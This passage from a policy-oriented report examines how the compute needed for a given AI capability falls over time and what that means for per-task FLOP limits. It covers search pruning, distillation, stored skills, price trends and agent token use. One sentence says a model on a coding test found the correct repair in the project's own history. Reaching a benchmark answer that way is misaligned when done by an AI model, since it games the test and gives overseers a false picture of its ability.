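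Two newer methods also use early evidence to decide which attempts to continue. Ren and colleagues' PreG generates the first 4,096 tokens of many attempts and finishes only the most confident 30%. *ParaTempo* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly prompts the model for a provisional answer in each attempt. It drops attempts whose answers keep changing, ends those whose answers have stabilized, and starts new branches from promising ones.

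| Method | Model | Test | Tokens saved | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 84.7% | Vote among 512 | 97.1% → 97.9% |
| DeepConf | GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 76.2% | Vote among 512 | 92.8% → 92.0% |
| MARS | Qwen3-next | BRUMO 2025 | 47.4% | Vote among 512 | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| MARS | Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 24.7% | Vote among 512 | 62.8% → 62.8% |
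| PreG | Qwen3-8B | BRUMO | 79.5% | Confidence-ranked vote | 81.6%, matched |
| ParaTempo | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2026, HMMT, GPQA Diamond | 18.1–30.3% | Majority vote | Similar |

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports that another method matched or beat majority voting with about half the inference compute.

The savings from DeepConf and MARS can't be multiplied together because they partly overlap. MARS saved a further 14 to 29% when it ran on top of DeepConf, but Chen and colleagues had first removed the part of DeepConf that decides how many attempts to make, which contributed to DeepConf's 84.7% saving.

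The largest saving is enough to bring a task under a limit like the 10¹⁷ FLOP in the worked example. The 512-attempt vote used about 10.8 million tokens per AIME problem, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with GPT-OSS-120B's 5.1 billion active parameters. DeepConf needed about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

But 512 attempts is a wasteful starting point. A single attempt by the same model was right 91.8% of the time and used about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. In Ren and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a vote among about 54 attempts scored 79.4%, and a vote among about five scored 76.5% with 90% fewer tokens. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a target should start from the most efficient method known to reach it.

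*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) raises a related doubt about DeepConf. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepConf's confidence score mostly reflected the length of an attempt. On MATH-500 problems where some attempts were correct and others wrong, ranking attempts from shortest to longest put a correct one above a wrong one 71.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for ranking by confidence. Stopping attempts on low confidence was no better than sampling fewer attempts with the same total compute. The audit covers one small model on fairly easy tests, so it doesn't refute the results for larger models, but it does show that those studies should include the same comparisons.

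Like speculative decoding, PreG can save time while using more operations. In one test on four chips, it finished 31% sooner than ordinary DeepConf voting but generated 8% more tokens.

### How training absorbs search

A developer can run a compute-intensive search once, keep the solutions that pass the check, and train the next model on them. That model is more likely to succeed on its first attempt, so it may need fewer attempts even if it is the same size. The same method can also train a smaller model.

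Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, using its neural network thousands of times to search for good moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict each game's winner and the moves that the search favoured, and the next round of search started from the improved network. By the end, the network without search had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, roughly that of a human professional. With search, the rating was 5,185, so the network had learned only part of what search could do.

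Language models can learn this way when a verifier can pick out correct attempts. In the Qwen team's test of an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a single attempt but not the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Before reasoning models existed, Jones (2021) measured how much search compute could be replaced by training compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On the 9 × 9 board, a model trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about 15 times less search compute. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position, the smallest search possible.

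If the same ratio held for the worked example, a tenfold increase in training compute would cut the compute needed for the task from 2 × 10¹⁷ to about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the ratio may be much worse for other work. The extra compute would still count toward a training total, but a per-task limit would apply only to the reduced amount used on the task.

The hundredfold saving assumed a cut from 20 attempts to four, which is more plausible if better training and better checking work together. Training alone would have to raise p from 14% to 53%. But if p rose only to 25% and the system stopped at the first verified success, it could solve 95% of tasks with at most 11 attempts per task and an average of 3.8. The hardest tasks would still use all 11 attempts, or 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly over the limit.

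### Stored solutions and reusable skills

A system can also reuse earlier work without any training, by storing a solution and looking it up when a similar task arises. An agent might spend hours working out how to operate an unfamiliar program, then save the steps as a script or written instructions, which developers often call a *skill*.

Suppose the system in the worked example solves a problem once, using 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and saves a 2,000-token summary of the method. For a similar problem, it reads the summary and writes a 5,000-token solution. By the rule of thumb, this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a seventieth of the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's coding test, in which it found the correct repair in a project's history, was an accidental case of reusing an earlier solution.

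A per-task limit could count earlier work in several ways. If it ignored that work, a company could build a library of results through many tasks that each stayed under the limit, then combine them. If it charged the full original search to every later use, a simple task could exceed the limit just by drawing on a published proof. Dividing the original compute among all the uses would be fairer, but nobody knows in advance how many there will be. None of these rules would work for a solution that someone else computed and published without records of the compute used.

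Stored solutions help most with repeated work. A new problem may still need a full search, and looking through a large library also takes tokens. For a dangerous capability, though, one successful search may be enough, since other people can copy the result without repeating the computation.

### Where more attempts don't help

The repeated-attempt formula assumes that the system can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt but also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, and the system submits the first attempt it accepts. The chance that this attempt is correct is

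**p / (p + (1 − p) × f)**

If 5% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has only a 51% chance of being correct, however many attempts the system makes. Cutting the verifier's error rate to 1% raises that chance to 84%. Keeping the error rate at 5% but raising the share of correct attempts to 25% raises it to 87%. A better verifier can therefore make possible a capability that extra attempts alone could not. Better models also reduce the harm a weak verifier does, because they produce fewer wrong answers for it to accept.

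Other tasks have no simple way to compare or check answers. As *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out, a majority vote needs answers in a fixed format, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so it can't be used directly on an essay or a research plan. Ord expects extra inference to help most where people can objectively verify the solution, as in some mathematics and programming.

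Agents also have the problem that their actions may be irreversible. A system can discard a bad program and write another, but it can't always take back an email or restore a deleted file. Yang and colleagues therefore had models draft several plans and carry out only one. This didn't raise the average score on either of their two sets of agent tasks, and it lowered the score on one by more than four points. But many runs failed before carrying out any plan, because a model returned no plan or an unreadable choice, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether comparing plans would work in better software.

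Attempts may also fail in the same way. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on half of its problems and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 25%, and the formula predicts that nine attempts would solve 90% of the problems. They would actually solve just under 50%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

Mallappa's data show a milder form of this. The small model solved 78.6% of its MATH-500 problems in a single attempt and 92.5% at least once in 16 attempts. If every attempt on every problem had had an independent 78.6% chance of success, 16 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

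Trying a problem with different methods can make the attempts less likely to fail in the same way. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* describes a method that alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program, and treats agreement between the two as strong evidence that the answer is correct. But both attempts can still start from the same misreading of the question. Because of such shared failures, the average success rate of a single attempt doesn't reliably predict how many problems a system will solve within a given number of attempts. Testers need to count that directly to estimate the required compute.

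## How fast the compute for a given capability is falling

Researchers estimate the efficiency rate g by comparing whole systems, because shorter reasoning, smaller models and better search produce overlapping savings. They choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest system that reached it at each date, and fit a line to the logarithm of its price. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls in a year. Most of these studies measure dollars, because companies publish prices but rarely operation counts. Applying the results to a limit in FLOP therefore requires converting dollars to operations, which adds a good deal of uncertainty.

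### Following one score over time

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks in 2025. One of their series follows the score that GPT-4 reached on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, in March 2023. Each model in the series matched or beat that score at a new record-low price:

| Date | Model | GPQA Diamond score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
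| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold per year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold per year because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The rate depends even more on the period measured, because nearly all of the fall happened by May 2024. Until then the price fell at a rate of over 130-fold per year, and over the following seven months it almost stopped changing.

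The price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year across the scores Epoch AI examined. According to the fitted prices in its data, the slowest decline was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. The price of matching GPT-4 on the same test fell about 36-fold per year. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it comes from only four models released within seven months. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

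These prices are per token, so they don't account for how many tokens a model needs. *OckBench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reasoning efficiency, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the outputs of reasoning models get about five times longer each year. If the price per token falls tenfold while answers become five times longer, the cost per question only halves. Later studies therefore multiply the price per token by the number of tokens used.

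*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of one correct answer. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost fell at an annual rate of 24.5-fold on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME.

### Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate

The most extensive estimate comes from a September 2026 report by Roodman and Emberson, also at Epoch AI. They calculated the lowest cost per question on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results as a fall of about 47% per quarter in the cost of reaching a given score. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after four quarters (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

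| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The slowdown in the last two rows matters for a limit aimed at new capabilities. If the logarithm of the price fell at a rate that declined steadily from the first figure to the second, the price would fall about 37-fold in the first year and a little over 9-fold in the second. A regulator who used the average rate would expect a 13-fold fall each year and would react much too slowly in the first.

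Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. If so, part of the rapid early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than lower compute use, and a limit in FLOP would erode more slowly than the early price trend suggests. The trend alone can't show how much of the fall is due to margins.

Their most striking example has the same problem. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average price of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, which Epoch AI calculates as a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold per year, far above the average.

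Three weeks after Luna's launch, OpenAI cut its price by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Roodman and Bye don't say which price they used, but the reduced one seems more likely. At that price, $0.0004 buys at most about 330 output tokens. At the original price, it buys at most about 67, which leaves little room for reasoning. If Epoch AI did use the reduced price, the same model with the same answers would have shown only a 145-fold fall at its launch price.

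### What remains without competition and cheaper chips

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate technical progress from the other causes of falling prices. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, combined them with Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model used, and calculated the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

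**ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t**

where s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The middle term accounts for the higher price of better scores, so the study can use models with many different scores instead of following one threshold. If β₂ is −1.1, for example, the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^1.1, or 3, in a year. The main results use only models that improved on earlier ones in either score or price.

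To reduce the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models. Any hosting company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices:

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware removed | 90% interval for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
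| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| AIME (practice problems) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4–7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | – | – | – |

The widely quoted rate of about 3 comes from the fourth column. The estimates from the two benchmarks are close, but their intervals range from slow improvement to a sevenfold fall each year. The software benchmark had too few open-weight models for a separate estimate. Even with all models included, its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall in price.

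The hardware correction may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% per year, so they divide by 1.43. But the title of the source they cite gives about 30% as the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the two estimates to about 3.5 and 3.6, a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

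The choice of models matters more. Including every open-weight model lowers the hardware-adjusted rate for GPQA Diamond to 0.85, which would mean the typical open model became slightly more expensive for its score. This doesn't contradict the main result, because developers build many models for speed or other tasks. The compute required for a capability depends on the most efficient system available, so the narrower set of models is the better guide to that compute.

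Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. *Cost-of-Pass* reports the opposite pattern on its two mathematics tests, where the cost of the harder test fell more slowly. A regulator therefore can't assume that efficiency always improves fastest on hard tasks or always on easy ones.

### From dollars to operations

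The price of a task depends on the number of operations, but also on what the chips cost, how much of their capacity the provider uses, and how much the provider charges above its costs:

**price = operations × chip cost per operation at full speed × markup / utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' full speed that the provider achieves, and markup is the price divided by the cost. Suppose that in one year the price falls by a factor G, the chip cost per operation falls by a factor h, utilisation rises by a factor u, and the markup falls by a factor m. Then

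**g = G / (h × u × m)**

Only changes in markup or subsidy affect the result. A company that always sells at twice its costs has a high markup, but m is 1, so the price trend needs no correction. A constant subsidy doesn't affect g, but a growing one makes efficiency appear to improve faster than it does. If a company sells at cost one year and at half its cost the next, the price halves without any saving in operations. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised this objection, noting that AI companies have investors who can fund large losses.

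Estimates exist for some of these factors, but they come from different models and periods. Applied to Epoch AI's 13-fold trend, they give a rough range:

| Correction | Divide by | Annual factor that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Price trend | – | 13 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.3 | 10 |
| Falling markups | 1.15 to 2.5 | 4.0 to 8.7 |
| Better utilisation and lower precision | 1.25 to 2 | 2.0 to 7.0 |

The markup figures are Gundlach and colleagues' rates for all models divided by their rates for open-weight ones, which gives 1.15 for GPQA Diamond and 2.5 for AIME. The last correction is mostly an assumption, because nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. A factor of 1.25 corresponds to a 20% fall in serving costs in a year, and a factor of 2 corresponds to a change that doubles a chip's speed, such as switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The corrections for chips and for precision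 may also overlap.

Luna's price cut shows how much the markup can matter. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the company's lower prices to greater efficiency. It reports that better low-level software helped cut the cost of serving a model by 20%, and that other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna and didn't overlap, they would lower its cost by about 30%, far less than the 80% price cut. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Neither source shows that Luna needed fewer operations per question after the cut.

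The open-weight estimate also needs a correction for utilisation, although Gundlach and colleagues describe it as a fall in the operations needed for a task. If utilisation and precision improved 1.25-fold per year, a rate of 3.2 would become about 2.6, and a twofold improvement would reduce it to 1.6. Open-weight prices may also differ from costs, since some hosts charge more for fast responses and others may sell at a loss to attract customers.

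In an earlier analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that some of the improvements they measured, such as lower precision and better scheduling, don't strictly save FLOP. They compared all models at current prices, so the models ran on roughly the same generation of chips and they didn't need to correct separately for hardware. For open-weight models, one method gave a price fall of 3- to 4-fold per year and another gave about 12-fold. They also split the price into the number of active parameters and the cost per parameter, and said that the trend in active parameters was the better measure of FLOP. That trend covers operations per token but leaves out the number of tokens per task.

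Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the open-weight GPQA estimate as a direct measure of the fall in inference compute. Because it comes from few models over a short period, he combines it with three estimates based on training. His central value is a fall of about 2.5-fold per year (0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale), with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He finds that this rate adds more uncertainty than all his other inputs combined to the question of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. The combined value may be no more accurate for a per-task limit than the inference estimate alone, since training a model more efficiently doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it.

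### Counting tokens and operations directly

Researchers can avoid the price conversion for open-weight models because their designs are public. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the operations used by 19 such models on five tests, from primary-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. It treats each reasoning setting as a separate entry, so gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort counts as three entries. This is close to what a regulator would need. Anyone who repeated the measurement every quarter with new models could calculate g.

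The best unit for such a measurement is operations per correct answer. A system that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per attempt and is right half the time needs 2 × 10¹⁴ per correct answer, while one that uses 6 × 10¹³ but is right only a quarter of the time needs 2.4 × 10¹⁴. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that also read images, uses this unit because models divide text into tokens differently and use different amounts of compute for each one. It cites results in which reasoning models of the same size and similar accuracy differed 3.3-fold in the tokens they used, a difference that a rate based only on parameters would miss. Operations per correct answer is still an average, and it can be low for a system that solves easy problems with little compute and never solves the hard ones, so the comparison must also hold the score fixed.

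For closed models, token counts are the nearest substitute for direct measures of compute. Epoch AI found that the tokens used on FrontierMath fell 8.6-fold between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, which is equivalent to about 25-fold per year. If compute per token rose in line with price, the number of operations fell 4.4-fold per year. Both rates are well above the open-weight estimate, but they come from one pair of models from one company.

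*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a less regular pattern across six benchmarks. Newer generations of models could solve more tasks on all six, but they did not use significantly fewer tokens on the tasks that models could solve in FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Token reductions on the other benchmarks were uneven, though the results on four of the six held up when the analysis was limited to tasks every model had solved.

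The two FrontierMath results can both be correct. Epoch AI compared a newer model at low effort with an older one at high effort because they had the same overall score. The broader study compared token use on solved tasks. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. Epoch AI's comparison comes closer to measuring the compute a given capability requires, because it holds the score fixed. The broader study is still evidence that newer models don't always use fewer tokens.

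### What the scores leave out

A fixed-score study assumes that two systems with the same score are equally capable. This becomes less reliable once the questions and answers have been online for years. If a small new model saw them in training, it can reach the target score without being as capable as the older, larger model, and the study will overestimate how fast the price is falling. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that removing six benchmarks flagged for possible contamination substantially lowered the estimated rate of price decline under two of three statistical methods.

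Brittle models have the same effect even when no test questions have leaked. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model came close to R1 on the 2024 AIME, so a study that set its threshold on that test would show a compute saving that disappears on the 2025 problems. Regulators can reduce this bias by using fresh questions, or by requiring a system to pass several tests of the same skill before they count it as having that skill.

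The number of systems tested also affects the estimated rate of decline. In 2023, evaluators had few models to choose from and usually ran each at one setting. By 2026, they could test dozens of models at several levels of effort. The lowest price found for a given score tends to fall as the sample grows, partly because the sample includes systems that earlier evaluators would have missed and partly because some systems reach the score by luck. If the first measurement missed a cheaper way to reach the score, both the starting price and the estimated rate are too high.

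Some errors may instead understate how fast compute is falling. Prices could fall more slowly than the number of operations if chips became more expensive or companies raised their markups. Evaluators also rarely tune a system to use as little compute as possible, so a company under pressure from a legal limit might find savings that don't appear in any benchmark results.

Most of the evidence comes from short questions with definite answers. An agent that works for hours may also need retries, tools and checks, and the compute these require may fall more slowly than the compute needed to answer an exam question. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, but this is not good evidence that the price stayed the same, because he measured token counts only once, in mid-2026, and applied them to earlier months. The SWE-bench Verified results are also too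 uncertain, so nobody yet has a reliable g for long agent tasks.

Factual recall is an exception, because newer models barely improve on older ones of the same size. Even if the slight upward trend in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is real, the parameters needed would fall by a factor of only about 1.3 per year. A limit aimed at a capability that depends on memorised knowledge could therefore last much longer than one aimed at mathematics, unless the model can look the facts up.

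### Which values of g to use

For short reasoning tasks, the best-supported central value of g is about 3, and the plausible range is 1.5 to 8. The range is based on the intervals in the open-weight estimates, and the rough conversion of Epoch AI's price trend falls within it. The central value may be somewhat too high if only the number of operations counts, because the open-weight estimates still include gains from using chips better. The FrontierMath comparison suggests that it could be too low for difficult mathematics.

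The time before a capability fits under the limit depends heavily on which value is right:

| g | Limit at half the compute needed today | Limit at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| 13 | 3.2 months | 10.8 months |

The crossing time is about five times as long when g is 1.5 as when it is 8, however strict the limit is. An error in g therefore matters more than most errors in measuring today's compute. If a regulator overestimates the compute needed for the task by 30%, a limit meant to be a tenth of the requirement would last about 11% less time than planned. If the regulator instead assumes a g of 3 and the true value is 8, the limit would last about 47% less time.

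Setting g to 13 means assuming that the whole fall in price comes from fewer operations, which is unlikely as an average. That value is still a useful stress test for newly reached mathematical capabilities, because the FrontierMath estimates run from 4.4 to 25 per year. For long agent tasks, the evidence doesn't support any particular value, so a regulator would need to measure their compute directly before setting a schedule.

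## Why frontier tasks use more compute even as old ones use less

The compute needed for any fixed task keeps falling, but as AI systems improve, people give them larger or harder tasks that take more compute than the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues, who measured how fast the price of reaching a given test score falls, also found that the price of running the best available model on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold per year. They explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

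Cottier (2025) warns in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that testing new reasoning models thoroughly may cost millions of dollars a year, but that without such tests it is hard to foresee which capabilities will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. A per-task limit is also becoming harder to set, because it must stay below the compute a dangerous task requires and above what ordinary work uses, and those two amounts are converging.

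### Tokens in long agent runs

Some of the best current figures on how compute grows with task size come from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, it compares the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to succeed. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Because the comparison uses only the successes that used the fewest tokens, wasteful agents can't explain the whole increase.

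The exact rate is less certain. AISI reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean tokens grow no faster than human time. But the round figures increase about a thousandfold, from thousands of tokens to millions, while human time increases only 60-fold, from a minute to an hour. Those figures may be imprecise, or the exponent may describe how human time grows with tokens.

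Individual results also show how large these runs have become. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's hacking suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original source code. The largest run AISI mentions comes from this benchmark, where one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

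These totals include text that the agent reads again at every step, and providers can avoid most of that computation by storing earlier results. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb gives:

| Total tokens | FLOP if the provider reuses 95% of them | FLOP if it reuses none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 30 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

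The 95% figure is only an illustration, and both columns leave out the compute used for attention. Even so, the 30-million-token run exceeds the worked example's 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in both columns.

Total use is growing even faster than these figures might suggest. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures use by what OpenAI's researchers would pay for their coding agents at public prices. This is weak evidence about compute per task, since the researchers may be starting more tasks.

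### Whether the extra cost lasts

In October 2025, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to work out how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from better training and how much from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and read off what it would score with only as many tokens as the older model. The difference between that score and the older model's score is the gain from training alone. He attributed the rest to longer reasoning:

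| Test | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning chains on the MATH problems were up to 30 times as long, so achieving the larger gain made each answer up to 30 times as expensive. Ord stresses that a company pays this cost again with every use. If training costs $100 million and the model answers a billion questions, training adds 10 cents to each answer. Answering two billion questions would cut that to 5 cents, but it wouldn't reduce the number of tokens in each answer.

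Ord's percentages attribute to longer reasoning a gain that also required the training. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and Ord himself says Sonnet 3.7 learned to do so through the training. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time among the models that offered the best performance for their price, then repeated the calculation with the price of running the test held constant. On GPQA Diamond, holding price constant cut the rate of progress by about half, which fits Ord's view reasonably well. On OTIS Mock AIME, it cut the rate by only about 15%, although Ord found the largest share of the gains from longer reasoning on that test. The move from ordinary models to reasoning models may have depended heavily on extra tokens, while later progress in mathematics may have come more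 from training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved scores on this test without directly raising the cost of inference.

In a February 2026 reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Denain agreed that new capabilities often need long and expensive outputs at first, but argued that the expense of any particular capability is temporary. In his example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, the slower end of his rough estimate, it costs $2,000 after two years. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) later reported a 13-fold yearly fall, which would bring the cost to about $300 after two years.

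Denain acknowledged that the decline might slow, because models can shrink only so far. He also pointed out that Ord's data on running costs included only models that were the best available at release, so the data could not show how cheap the same work became afterwards.

Ord and Denain also disagreed about whether developers could use more training instead of more inference. Ord used a chart OpenAI published with o1 to estimate that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. On that chart, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Denain considered this weak evidence because it came from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. He cited a newer training method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply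 with compute as those of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, though at much smaller scales than o1. If he is right, developers may be able to move more of the work into training, and compute per task would rise more slowly.

The two positions are compatible because they describe different tasks. A customer who wants last year's capability will pay much less for it this year, but one who always wants the newest capability may face a high price every year, since the capability they want keeps changing. Under a per-task limit, the first customer's work falls further below the limit over time, while the second customer's work approaches it.

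### More work or more compute for the same work

Compute use per task can rise for two reasons, which Greenblatt distinguishes in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model may be completing a larger task, one that would also take a person longer, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job that a person would do for $100. If a newer agent spends $20 on a $1,000 job, the cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 2% of the human cost. If the newer agent instead spends $20 on the original job, it costs 20% as much as the person, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the person. For ordinary work, there is therefore an economic ceiling on how much agents can spend on the same job, but spending per task can keep growing as long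 as agents can handle larger jobs.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress during 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they don't test it. AISI's figures offer some support, because even the successful runs that use the fewest tokens use more of them on longer tasks.

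*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, measured the second kind of growth by giving models larger budgets for the same problems. The benefit differed greatly between tests:

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
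| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

Customers have little reason to use more compute on the medical questions, whatever the limit, but some will pay ten times as much for a better chance of solving a hard mathematics problem. A FLOP count doesn't show whether a customer is doing that or running an agent on a large but routine software project.

### Improving beyond the training budget

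How far ordinary use can grow also depends on the useful budget, the compute per task beyond which a model's results stop improving. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that this budget used to depend closely on training but no longer always does. During reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks with a limit on the length of its reasoning. If that limit was 100,000 tokens, an older kind of model would improve up to about 100,000 tokens and then stop. A newer kind could keep improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*.

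To keep one unusually long training task from distorting the measure, he defines N as the compute per task that covers 99% of all the compute used in training. At most 1% of the training compute then goes to tasks larger than N. He describes what happens beyond N with two numbers:

- The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.
- The *slope* is the share of the expected improvement that the model actually achieves beyond N, if one extends the trend from below N.

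Suppose a model scores 50% at N, after gaining 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, it would score 70% at 100 times N. If it actually scores 60%, it has gained half as much as expected, so its slope at that point is 0.5. If N is 10¹⁶ FLOP and the ceiling is 20, the useful budget is 20 times N, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the same as for the task in the worked example. Without extrapolation, the budget would be 10¹⁶ FLOP, and giving this model more time would not help it do the task.

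Tillman argues by contrasting generations of models. He places early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the first group, and thinks developers began to master extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't measure the ceiling or the slope directly, because developers don't publish how much compute their training tasks used.

AISI's results partly fit his account. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* defines a plateau as a gain of less than one percentage point in a model's score per tenfold increase in tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, plateaued earlier than most of their successors. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on the hacking exercises, all ten were still improving at the end of the tested range. The software around the main six models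 replaced older text with a summary whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens, which let them continue far beyond what they could read at once.

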